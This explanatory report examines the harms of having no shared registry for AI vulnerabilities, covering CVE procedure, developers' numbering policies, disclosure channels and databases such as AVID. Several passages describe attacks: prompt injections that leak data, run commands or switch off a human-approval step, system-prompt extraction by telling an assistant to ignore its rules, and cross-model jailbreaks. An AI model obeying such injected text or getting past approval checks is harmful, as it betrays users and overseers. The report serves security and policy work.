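# The harms of having no common registry for AI vulnerabilities

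## What a vulnerability registry does and what counts as an AI vulnerability

A vulnerability registry is a shared catalogue that gives each security flaw one identifier and one public record, so that people who have never spoken can be sure they mean the same flaw. For ordinary software, the catalogue is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international programme that the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains with US government backing. CVE issued its first identifiers in 1999. It had about 140,000 entries in August 2020 (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, 2020) and 327,000 by 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026).

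Much security work depends on these numbers. Spring and colleagues, who worked at a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, gave the example of US federal rules that require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities. Officials usually take "known" to mean "in the National Vulnerability Database", which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. In practice, therefore, federal civilian agencies have no duty to patch a flaw without one.

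Many flaws in AI systems are never recorded in a shared registry. Someone who finds a prompt that bypasses a chatbot's safeguards, for example, will typically post it online or fill in the developer's form. It is hard to judge how much harm this causes without first seeing what a registry does for a flaw that fits it well.

### One ordinary flaw, from report to patch

Triton Inference Server is NVIDIA's open-source program for running AI models in response to requests from applications. In 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that a stranger could take over such a server remotely. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that an oversized request produced an error message containing the name of a private region of the server's memory. Triton also lets clients name a memory region for exchanging data quickly, but it did not check whether they were allowed to use that region.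 An attacker could therefore submit the leaked name, then read and overwrite the server's internal data. Wiz saw several ways to go from there to running code of the attacker's choice. The bug was in the software that serves the models and did not involve anything a model had learned.

Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged it the next day. On 4 August, 81 days after the report, NVIDIA released a patch and a security bulletin. Wiz published its account the same day but withheld the details of the final step. This process is called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected suppliers first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. It works only if the finder can identify the supplier and the supplier is able to confirm and repair the problem.

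NVIDIA then had to turn the report into one or more numbered vulnerabilities. The CVE programme authorises CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign identifiers, each within a stated scope. There were about 120 CNAs in 2020 and more than 530 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). NVIDIA is the CNA for its own products. It first had to decide how many flaws Wiz had found. Two flaws are separate under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) if a supplier could fix one without fixing the other. (A revised version, 4.2.0, took effect in August 2026.) NVIDIA gave the chain three identifiers, including CVE-2025-23319 for a write past the end of a buffer in the component that runs Python models.

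An identifier first makes it easier to tell whether two reports describe the same bug. On 3 June, less than three weeks after Wiz's report, NVIDIA received another report of a Triton error message that gave away sensitive information. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes the flaw, which sounds very much like the first step in Wiz's report but could equally be a neighbouring bug in the same code. Comparing the two descriptions does not settle which it is, but comparing two identifiers would.

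NVIDIA published the record itself on 6 August, within the 72 hours that the rules allow after an identifier becomes public. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) gives the vendor, the product, the affected versions (everything before 25.07), a short description and a link to the bulletin. It also gives a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of mistake rather than individual vulnerabilities. NVIDIA chose CWE-805, access to a buffer with an incorrect length value. The record also includes NVIDIA's severity score of 8.1, or "high", from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns attributes of a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs a password, into a number from 0 to 10.

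Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, worked on the record next. They add scores, weakness types and product names to bare CVE records in a form that software can match. According to GCVE (2025), a European database that republishes CVE records with these additions, the analysts wrote a machine-readable name for Triton with 25.07 as the first safe version, filed the bug under CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) instead of CWE-805, and scored it 9.8, "critical". Their score differs from NVIDIA's in one input, the complexity of the attack, which NVIDIA judged high and the NVD judged low.

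Other organisations added their own information under the same number. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that it had seen no exploitation. Red Hat, a software company, listed one of its products as unaffected. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, repeats the fixed version and the NVD's severity inputs, so readers get a different severity rating from it than from NVIDIA's record. A registry lets anyone trace this disagreement to the one input behind it, though it evidently does not make experts agree about severity.

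(A bug published today might get less of this attention. NIST (2026) announced in April that, with CVE submissions up 263% between 2020 and 2025, it would enrich only priority records at once and would no longer routinely add a second score where a CNA had supplied one.)

On 11 August Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, released a rule for Triton. The scanner relies on the version number the server reports and does not try the attack, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Triton &lt; 25.07 Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2025). If that number is below 25.07, the scanner lists nine Triton CVEs, including Wiz's three. A separate rule, Tenable's *NVIDIA Triton Detected* (2025), first detects that a Triton server is present. Spring and colleagues describe the same kind of lookup as normal practice across the industry. The lookup depends on the product name and the first version without the bug,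 both taken from the record.

The last step is repair. A company's security team sees a critical finding on one of its servers, follows the CVE number to NVIDIA's bulletin, and upgrades to version 25.07. The next scan detects the new version and no longer reports the finding. Security people call this a fix because it removes the vulnerable code. A mitigation, such as filtering traffic to the server, only makes the code harder to exploit.

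### Where AI vulnerabilities sit

The centre where Spring and colleagues worked defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The CVE programme's definition includes the same wording. An AI vulnerability is such a condition or behaviour in an AI system's model, its data or the software around them. Because the definition includes behaviours, a vulnerability can exist without a faulty line of code.

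*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that are easily confused with "vulnerability". A *flaw* is the broadest and also includes safety failures and undesirable effects with no attacker. A chatbot that gives a dangerous dose in answer to an honest question about medicine has a flaw, even though nobody has breached its security. An *incident* is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. *FLARE-AI* defines "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard", but notes that safety engineers use "hazard" while security staff use "vulnerability". The Triton bug was a vulnerability from the day NVIDIA shipped it, and a break-in that exploited it would have been an incident.

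*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) separates catalogues of weaknesses from catalogues of incidents. In the largest incident catalogue it reviews, contributors reliably fill in the date, the system, the deployer and the people harmed, but the fields for classifying an incident, including how the system failed, are optional and often empty. Such an entry helps people understand the harm but is of little use to someone checking whether their own system has the same weakness.

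AI vulnerabilities can occur in at least five places. The most familiar is the serving software, which is where the Triton bug was. CVE handles these flaws easily.

A model also runs inside an application, which is the code that fetches documents, keeps track of users and lets the model call tools such as a mail client. *Prompt injection* usually does its damage in the application. The attacker places text in the model's input, perhaps hidden in a web page that the user has asked an assistant to summarise, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The harm depends largely on what the application allows the model to do. An AI working group within the CVE programme told the CVE Board that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

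Model files are a third place where vulnerabilities can occur. Some formats can carry executable code along with the model's parameters, and that code runs when somebody loads the file. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes the vulnerability to the format and the loading software, and notes that converting the file to a safer format removes the risk.

*Data poisoning* is tampering with training or reference data to change how a model behaves. For example, an attacker could make an image classifier mislabel any picture that contains a hidden trigger. NVIDIA regards deliberate poisoning as the only case in which a model itself might merit a CVE entry, because the poisoned parameters form a distinct file that people can track.

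The last possible kind of AI vulnerability lies in the model's behaviour. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It can work even when all the software runs as its programmers intended, so NVIDIA argues that the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit hostile inputs. NVIDIA has a stake in this question, since it would have to assign identifiers to flaws in its own products and answer for them.

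The boundaries between these places are not sharp. A prompt injection exploits both a model's tendency to follow instructions in its input and the broad permissions an application gives it, and an outside finder often cannot tell which supplier should act. Researchers also classify vulnerabilities differently. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts CVE records into only three classes: non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. The CVE programme's rules determine which kinds of vulnerability can receive an identifier.

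### Why behaviour fits a record badly

Before anyone fills in the Triton record for a jailbreak, the supplier has to confirm the report, which is difficult because the same prompt can yield different outputs on different runs. If a jailbreak works three times in ten, a developer who tries it twice may well see nothing wrong. A later retest is also inconclusive, because a run of refusals may mean that the developer has solved the problem or only that it has become rarer.

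A version field entry such as "everything before 25.07" has no easy counterpart for a model that people reach through many products. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking. People use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, version, access channel and location to repair a flaw. Most of the 12 reporting systems the team reviewed have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

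An AI vulnerability may also have no patched version to list in its registry entry. Yonatan Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, expects that some AI issues will never receive a vendor patch and that organisations will have to rely on tighter permissions for tools, checks on inputs and outputs, and monitoring (Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*). These mitigations differ from one customer to the next, and a scanner that compares version numbers cannot detect them.

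Finally, some jailbreaks work against models from many developers. Under CVE's counting rule, products that are vulnerable because they share code get one identifier, and other vulnerable products should get separate ones. Rival developers' models may be vulnerable to the same string of text even if they share no code. Read literally, the rule would then assign several identifiers to what the finder regards as one discovery.

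NVIDIA goes further and concludes from difficulties like these that numbering an attack separately for each model would add noise. In its view, an identifier is worth having only if it helps users find and repair a problem in one particular model, and most attacks work against the whole class of models. This is a fair objection to numbering jailbreaks in general. Spring and colleagues distinguish an instance (this server has the bug), a vulnerability in a product (the level of a CVE identifier) and a category (the level of CWE), and "jailbreak" is plainly a category. But the objection has less force for a specific prompt that defeats a specific version of a model, which is much closer to a product vulnerability. Spring and colleagues also thought identifiers would be useful even without a patch, because they give machine-learning researchers and the people who defend working systems a common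 object to talk about.

### The claim as a chain of harms

Keller's post briefly argues that the lack of a common registry does damage. The post comes from a security vendor that sells tools for deciding which exposures to fix first, and it offers no measurements, such as counts of duplicate reports, exposures that scanners missed or days lost before a repair. It also combines several claims of harm that could each be true or false independently of the others.

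- **Scatter.** Findings lie across blogs, code repositories and individual advisories, and defenders have to know where to look.
- **Unmatched duplicates.** Researchers and suppliers use different labels for the same issue, so nobody can merge the reports with confidence.
- **Incomparable severity.** Each source rates seriousness in its own way, and security teams struggle to put the ratings on one scale.
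- **Missed scans.** Scanners have nothing to look for, and the owners of vulnerable systems do not learn that they are exposed.
- **Failed automation.** Software that ranks work by identifier and score has no entry to rank.
- **Slow repair.** Without a common description it is harder to write detections, design mitigations and set deadlines, and the time from discovery to fix grows.

The Triton case gives some reason to doubt that a registry would fix all six problems. An identifier and a public record would help most with scatter, and also with duplicates if the people assigning numbers could agree on what counts as the same flaw. They are less certain to help with severity, since the Triton bug had a number and still received two scores. Tenable's scanner needed a version to compare as well as a number, and a jailbreak might have no such version. Slow repair could have a different cause,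 since a developer may understand a jailbreak well and still not know how to stop it.

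## Which AI flaws receive a CVE identifier

A flaw gets a CVE identifier when a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) decides that it is a vulnerability and that somebody has published it or soon will. The CVE Program's 2024 rules forbid CNAs to base that decision solely on the type of technology, and give artificial intelligence and cloud services as examples. AI flaws are therefore formally eligible on the same terms as any others, but in practice the outcome mostly depends on whether the flaw has an ordinary security effect and whether the supplier is willing to assign an identifier.

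### The test, applied to four flaws

The programme's definition of a vulnerability has two halves. The first covers a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means exposing secrets, tampering with data or knocking a service out. The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. A flaw should also have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, and CNAs should leave out any that have none. Most of these provisions use "should", which the programme defines as a recommendation, so CNAs have considerable discretion. If a CNA cannot decide after an honest effort, it should assign a number.

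A code bug in a model server easily qualifies for a CVE identifier. For example, a bug in the Triton model server that let an unauthenticated attacker read and overwrite the server's memory received one without anyone having to define an AI vulnerability.

A prompt injection flaw that leaks private data can also receive a CVE identifier. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the record for CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track tasks. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private task, which is a clear loss of confidentiality. The record includes the usual version ranges, starting at GitLab 16.0 and ending at three fixed releases.

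Suppose a prompt gets a chatbot to write instructions for making a weapon but gives the attacker no access or data. A typical jailbreak like this is not eligible for a CVE identifier, though the definition is loose enough that a finder could argue that the developer's content rules are a security policy and that the jailbreak violates them. CNAs should not count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques as a vulnerability, and a model's trained refusals and content filters fit that description well. The exceptions are when a technique is fundamentally ineffective or when there is a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented it. For instance, a coding error that made a filter skip every message above a certain length would be eligible.

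A poisoned dataset is the least certain of the four cases. CNAs *may* treat a product as vulnerable when someone has modified it to be malicious, such as through a backdoor or other supply-chain compromise. A poisoned dataset or model that anyone can download therefore seems to qualify, at the CNA's discretion. A dataset that never left the developer's servers does not qualify, because CNAs should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. Any identifier would have to go to the model trained on that dataset.

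### Filter bypasses and leaks

The CVE programme's AI working group has been trying to turn these general rules into guidance for AI products since August 2024. Little of its work is public. The CVE Board's minutes for 1 October 2025 describe a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, focused on prompt injection and on code that runs when someone loads a saved model. Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The minutes do not record the criteria.

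According to Keller's second-hand account, the group's early view is that a prompt injection that amounts to a detection bypass should generally get no CVE identifier. One that produces a classic security weakness, such as hidden functionality or the exposure of personal data, can get one. His account is probably accurate because it closely matches the published rule on imperfect detection, but it is a vendor's summary of a draft.

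The distinction is easier to apply to some flaws than to others. One record in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a list of CVE records classed as prompt injection, concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package that lets AI agents do things such as run code. An attacker could use a crafted prompt to switch off the step at which a human approves the code, and then run any Python program on the machine. The attack bypassed a safeguard, but that safeguard was ordinary software with a security flaw. Amazon assigned the flaw CVE-2026-78379 and scored its severity 9.2 out of 10 on the latest version of CVSS.

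OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant, is a harder case. Users could get the assistant to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, by telling it to ignore its rules. VulnCheck, a security company that acts as a CNA, treated this as a minor loss of confidentiality and assigned CVE-2026-126767, as CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* shows. Another CNA could have treated it as a model producing text it should not have. The working group's distinction does not clearly settle which classification is right, because the answer depends on whether the hidden instructions count as a secret.

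### What developers are willing to number

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's supplier, has the right of first refusal to assign a CVE identifier. A developer's own policy therefore strongly affects which of its flaws receive one.

OpenAI (2025) published its policy for assigning CVE identifiers on 20 November 2025. The policy covers technical security flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. It excludes what OpenAI calls model safety vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and bypasses of its content policies, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI will generally assign identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to "server-side issues", meaning those on its own machines. A flaw must also be exploitable and important, which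 rules out misconfigurations and fixes that only add a further layer of defence.

The policy also covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. Excluding bugs that staff catch before release is unremarkable, since no customer ever had them, but the exclusion is harder to defend for software that customers have already installed, because they need to upgrade no matter who found the flaw. GitLab does publish CVE identifiers for flaws its own staff find. In October 2026, for example, it published CVE-2026-96893, a flaw that could let one user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and have commands run in other users' names, and credited one of its employees with the discovery.

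Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* gives its scope as the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Including services allows Anthropic to number flaws in its hosted products but doesn't guarantee that it will. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) is of little help here because it covers flaws that Anthropic's models find in other people's software, while a separate policy covers outside reports about Anthropic itself. Flaws in Anthropic's products received numbers before it became a CNA. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities &amp; Metrics* (2026) counted 27 CVE records associated with the company by 12 May 2026, the earliest from August 2025, and other CNAs must have assigned them.

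Microsoft and Google have gone further than OpenAI on hosted products. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install, and Google Cloud made a similar commitment that November. Microsoft has applied this approach to AI. *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (Jordan, 2025) lists CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in the hosted assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. The same flaw would probably not have received a CVE identifier under OpenAI's policy.

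A supplier's refusal may not be final. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign an identifier, fails to answer within 72 hours, or has documented in advance that it will not assign one, the case goes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another CNA to assign an identifier, again within 72 hours. OpenAI's statement on server-side issues looks very much like a refusal documented in advance, so a finder could try to get an identifier without OpenAI's cooperation. The finder would have to publish the flaw first, though, and care enough about the identifier to pursue it.

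### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA thinks that models should generally not get CVE identifiers, with a possible exception for deliberately poisoned ones. It sorts the proposals for model CVEs into three categories. Some describe bugs in the software that wraps or serves a model, such as careless handling of user sessions, and in these cases the software should get the identifier. Others describe supply-chain problems, including tampered parameters and poisoned datasets, which NVIDIA would mostly handle by checking where files came from and whether they are authentic. The rest describe statistical behaviours common to machine-learning models, such as memorising some training data or giving wrong answers when an attacker subtly alters the input.

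NVIDIA compares jailbreaks, and the theft of a model by someone who queries it often enough to copy its behaviour, to blind SQL injection. In that attack, someone sends crafted queries through an insecure web application and extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database answers each query correctly, and the flaw is in the application, which should not have passed the queries on. In addition to requiring that an identifier help the users of one particular model, NVIDIA requires that the model have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. It expects almost no proposal to pass either test.

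Prompt injections usually seem to do their damage through the application built around a model. Vibe-Trading, an AI trading agent, passed commands written by its model straight to the operating system, with no list of permitted commands and no approval step. Anyone who could plant instructions in a web page that the agent read could run commands as the machine's administrator. VulnCheck assigned the flaw CVE-2026-114107 and gave version 0.1.7 of the application as the fix, so a separate identifier for the underlying model would have added nothing.

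NVIDIA's reading of the CVE rules is more questionable. NVIDIA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, but this is only the first half of the CVE definition. The second half includes behaviours that violate an unwritten policy, so a model that works as designed can still have a vulnerability. NVIDIA also reserves CVEs for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but CVE Numbering Authorities should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

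Five years earlier, Spring and colleagues had considered the opposite position in a thought experiment about assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in machine-learning algorithms and trained models. They concluded that this would require no change to the rules then in force, and that a trained model was "fairly clearly" a product. They also had a precedent in CVE-2004-2761, which covers MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. MD5 works exactly as its designers specified, but it received an identifier because attackers can construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

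Under the current CVE rules, if there is no secure way to use some functionality, the products that depend on it share a single identifier. A flaw shared by all AI models would then need only one record, which weakens the argument that such a flaw is too general to receive an identifier.

But people who relied on MD5 could switch to a better algorithm, whereas nobody can offer language model users a model that is immune to jailbreaks. Spring and colleagues recognised this problem, and noted that vulnerability management assumes someone is responsible for a fix. The centre where they worked had already published a note, VU#425163, about how attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters) give any wrong answer they choose. The note has no CVE identifier. If it did, the identifier would apply to an enormous range of systems, and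 an administrator who found it in a scan would have no particular action to take. NVIDIA's objection that such an identifier would not help users seems right here.

Another of their examples also supports NVIDIA's position, perhaps unintentionally. Before there were self-driving cars, a sticker on a stop sign that confused an image classifier was not a security problem. An unchanged classifier could become vulnerable because somebody put it in a car. If the danger depends that much on the deployment, people will usually learn more from an identifier for the deployed product than from one for the model.

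So NVIDIA is probably right about where most identifiers should go, though the rules do not forbid assigning them elsewhere. But its position depends on application suppliers giving identifiers to the flaws in their products, and suppliers of hosted applications often do not.

### Flaws that customers cannot patch

A prompt injection flaw in ChatGPT can end up without a CVE identifier even if everyone agrees that it is a vulnerability. Under NVIDIA's principle, the identifier belongs to the application, which OpenAI makes. But ChatGPT runs largely on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI generally does not assign CVE identifiers to server-side issues.

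Seven issues in ChatGPT that became public in late 2025, and that attackers might have used to leak personal data, probably received no CVE identifiers. This inference is based on OpenAI's policy and on Keller's post, which mentions the seven as examples of flaws that typically get no identifier. Keller cites no identifier for any of them, but he does not say that he checked each one or that anybody requested one.

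Keller's explanation is that such issues concern how a system behaves, not a discrete defect that someone can patch. This does not fit well with the distinction he attributes to the working group, under which a prompt injection can qualify for a CVE identifier if it exposes personal data. GitLab's leak of private tasks also came from an AI feature following the wrong instructions, and it has a CVE record. The more important difference may be that GitLab's customers had software versions to upgrade.

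There is a reasonable case for not assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in hosted services. An identifier is mostly used to tell people which of their systems need an update. If the supplier has already fixed its servers, customers have nothing to install, and the record lengthens queues that are already too long. The CVE rules offer some support, since a CNA should not assign an identifier to a flaw that nobody intends to publish. A supplier that fixes its own service and tells no one has therefore not broken the rules.

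However, customers use vulnerability records for more than patching. CNAs should publish a flaw and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if it "requires action or risk assessment" by anyone other than the supplier. A company whose staff used a leaky assistant for three months might want to search its logs, replace passwords that appeared in the chats, or warn its own clients. In its record for another flaw in Strands Agents Tools, which could reveal passwords and access keys for cloud services, Amazon told users to upgrade and to replace any credentials the agent could have accessed, because upgrading does not secure keys that have already been stolen. Users would have needed to replace those credentials even if Amazon had run the software itself and fixed it overnight.

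Without an identifier, customers of a hosted service also have no precise way to refer to a flaw. A bank that asks its AI supplier "were we affected by this?" has to describe the flaw in words or send a link to a blog post, and its other suppliers may describe the same flaw differently. An identifier would help even if no scanner used it.

A CVE record can describe a hosted product even though customers never see a version number, because a CNA can identify the affected product by dates as well as versions. A date range such as "affected until 4 August" is less useful to a scanner than a version range such as "before 25.07", but it is what someone searching old logs needs.

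Some server-side bugs may not need a CVE identifier. If a supplier can establish from its own logs that nobody exploited a flaw, customers have little to do. The case for an identifier is strongest when data may already have leaked, as with many of the prompt injections that people worry about most. How much harm the missing records have caused is unknown, since nobody seems to have counted the customers who would have acted on one.

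### How many AI flaws have identifiers

Published totals differ by a factor of a hundred for the same year.

| Source of the count | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | CVEs in AI frameworks and their implementations | 2024 | 4 |
| Jordan | The same | Part of 2025 | 13 |
| Wallarm, as Jordan reports it | AI-related vulnerabilities, broadly defined | 2024 | Over 400 |
| Maugeri | CVEs relevant to AI | 2021–2025 | About 2,000 |
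| Maugeri | CVEs involving attacks on AI itself | 2021–2025 | About 670 |
| GCVE | CVEs that cite CWE-1427 | To mid-October 2026 | 19 |
| CIRCL | CVEs that cite CWE-1427 | To mid-November 2026 | 29 |

Jordan accuses Wallarm, which sells security for programming interfaces, of counting almost any flaw near such an interface as an AI vulnerability. He has a point, but his own search is not clean either. His list for 2025 includes a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, which is a utility for tuning PC motherboards and has "AI" in its name. It also leaves out GitLab's CVE-2024-3303, a textbook prompt injection published in February 2025, which does not appear in his 2024 list either. (His company sells security software too, and his post argues that the number of AI vulnerabilities is small.)

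Maugeri used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records, with one agent proposing a label and another criticising it. The system marked 1.57% as relevant to AI. Two thirds of those, or 1.05% of all records, were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and the other 0.52% involved attacks on AI itself. The totals in the table are these percentages applied to 128,000. They are many times larger than Jordan's, even for attacks on AI itself, probably because a classifier that reads every description catches records that a search for known AI products misses, along with some that do not belong.

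The count of records that cite CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection, looks more objective because the people who wrote the records chose the label. The count was growing quickly in late 2026, as at least six of the 29 records in CIRCL's copy date from the four weeks after GCVE's copy was made. It is still tiny compared with the 48,171 CVEs that Infosecurity Magazine reports for 2025 alone.

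The number of CVE records labelled CWE-1427 is also an unreliable measure of prompt injection. The type joined the CWE list only after a submission in June 2024, so older flaws had to be filed under other types. Its formal definition covers applications that build prompts so that the model cannot distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. MITRE warns in its guidance that jailbreaks, and injections that arrive through untrusted third-party content, may need a different type. VulnCheck nevertheless used CWE-1427 for Vibe-Trading, where the hostile text came from documents and web pages. Another CNA could follow the guidance and file an almost identical flaw under a different type, and a search for CWE-1427 would then miss it.

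All of these totals leave out flaws that never received an identifier. Most jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text will be missing, as will many flaws in hosted chatbots. A small number of AI CVEs is therefore poor evidence that AI systems have few vulnerabilities.

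## Where the other findings are reported and published

A finding without a CVE identifier usually still reaches somebody. The finder may send it to the developer, to an organisation that coordinates reports or to a public database, or may post it online. These channels accept different kinds of findings, and several publish nothing.

### Developers' forms and inboxes

Developers tend to separate security flaws from bad outputs. Anthropic takes reports of security flaws through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd. Both are bug bounty platforms, companies that receive and sort outside researchers' reports for developers. Google runs its own programme. Prompts that only produce forbidden text are reported elsewhere, if at all. OpenAI has a separate form for content violations, aimed at ordinary users. Google divides attacks on prompts into four categories and accepts three of them in its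 bounty programme, according to Longpre and colleagues.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both report jailbreaks themselves, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting serious ones (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, 2026). Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher has to be accepted first and then sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers every finding. Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit to that programme without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic.

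Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google instead points people to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they could mark a single answer as unsafe but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it, and nobody acknowledged their report.

SpaceXAI gives an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company's staff may have acted on the report, but neither Barton-Cooper nor the model's users had any way to know.

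### Organisations that pass reports on

A finder can also report a vulnerability to an intermediary. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre where Spring and colleagues worked, has taken reports about companies' products since 1988. Its staff coordinate disclosure with the affected suppliers and publish an advisory once fixes are out. The centre accepts reports about any developer's AI systems.

0DIN, a bounty platform that Mozilla runs, does similar work but covers only AI systems. Its staff deal with affected vendors on the finder's behalf, and its reporting form has only 10 fields. Some of its findings later become public through the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which imported jailbreak results from 0DIN in 2026.

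CISA takes reports too, but its form is for security incidents, especially those that affect government and critical infrastructure. A researcher who has found a weakness that nobody has exploited would have little to put in it.

### AVID

AVID comes closest to a CVE list for AI, at least in its design. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs it. The database holds two kinds of record. A "vulnerability" describes one general way in which AI fails, like a CVE entry, and a "report" documents one example of it. AVID launched with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. In a March 2026 paper, Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 public vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports.

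AVID's *Database* still listed the same 40 vulnerabilities in mid-March 2026, but the number of reports had grown greatly, with that year's numbering reaching 709. Majumdar explains this growth in *What's New in AVID*. The maintainers narrowed the database to general-purpose AI, which covers large generative models, the tools for building on them, and the applications and agents built with them. Because early contributors had disliked filling in a long form, the maintainers also wrote software that turns the output of automated tests, or even a single web page, into a draft report.

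AVID covers less than its total of about 700 reports suggests. Most of the reports appear to come from runs of Garak, an automated tool that sends a model batches of prepared attacks. Each type of attack on each model gets its own report, so one model can account for more than 80. Of the first 253 reports from 2026, over 90 concern flaws that already had CVE identifiers, including a long series in the AI agent OpenClaw. About 65 others describe jailbreaks and prompt injections, with names such as "Hex Recipe Book" and "Chemist's Essay", most of which work against several models. These reports, which probably came from 0DIN, do the most to fill the gap left by CVE.

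AVID's maintainers have stopped adding vulnerabilities for now because, according to Majumdar, the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) also call for clear standards for classifying AI weaknesses. The maintainers' caution is understandable, since the 40 existing entries include a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car and a security robot that fell into a fountain, which are incidents rather than vulnerabilities.

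But the pause affects AVID's vulnerability records, the part of AVID that most resembles a registry. One of Garak's attacks rewrites a harmful request in the past tense, and AVID has separate reports of it for the models Kimi-K2, Mistral Small and rnj-1. A vulnerability record could have linked these reports and given everyone one number to cite.

### Databases of incidents and attacks

The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use, mostly from news coverage. Krawczyk and colleagues put it at 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026. Reports outnumber incidents because several news stories often cover one event. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database's editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July, reaching number 1618. Atherton had counted 108 from November to January.

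Few of these entries would help someone secure an AI system. Of the 148 new ones, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 25 political influence campaigns, and 19 errors in legal, journalistic and other formal records, such as invented citations. Only 11 are in the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those involve criminals using AI as a tool. Incident 1556 does describe an attack on an AI system. Someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. The database also has a category for potential harms, but a weakness found in a test is unlikely to appear if it never reached the news.

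The database's growth doesn't measure how fast harms are increasing either. Atherton warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The latest batch has many incidents from Kosovo because he worked backwards through the local press.

The OECD (2025) runs the largest collection, a monitor of news articles about AI that had about 17,000 incidents and hazards by September 2026. One entry is a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand in a simulation. A collection this broad may help with following public concern about AI, but a security team would have to discard nearly all of it.

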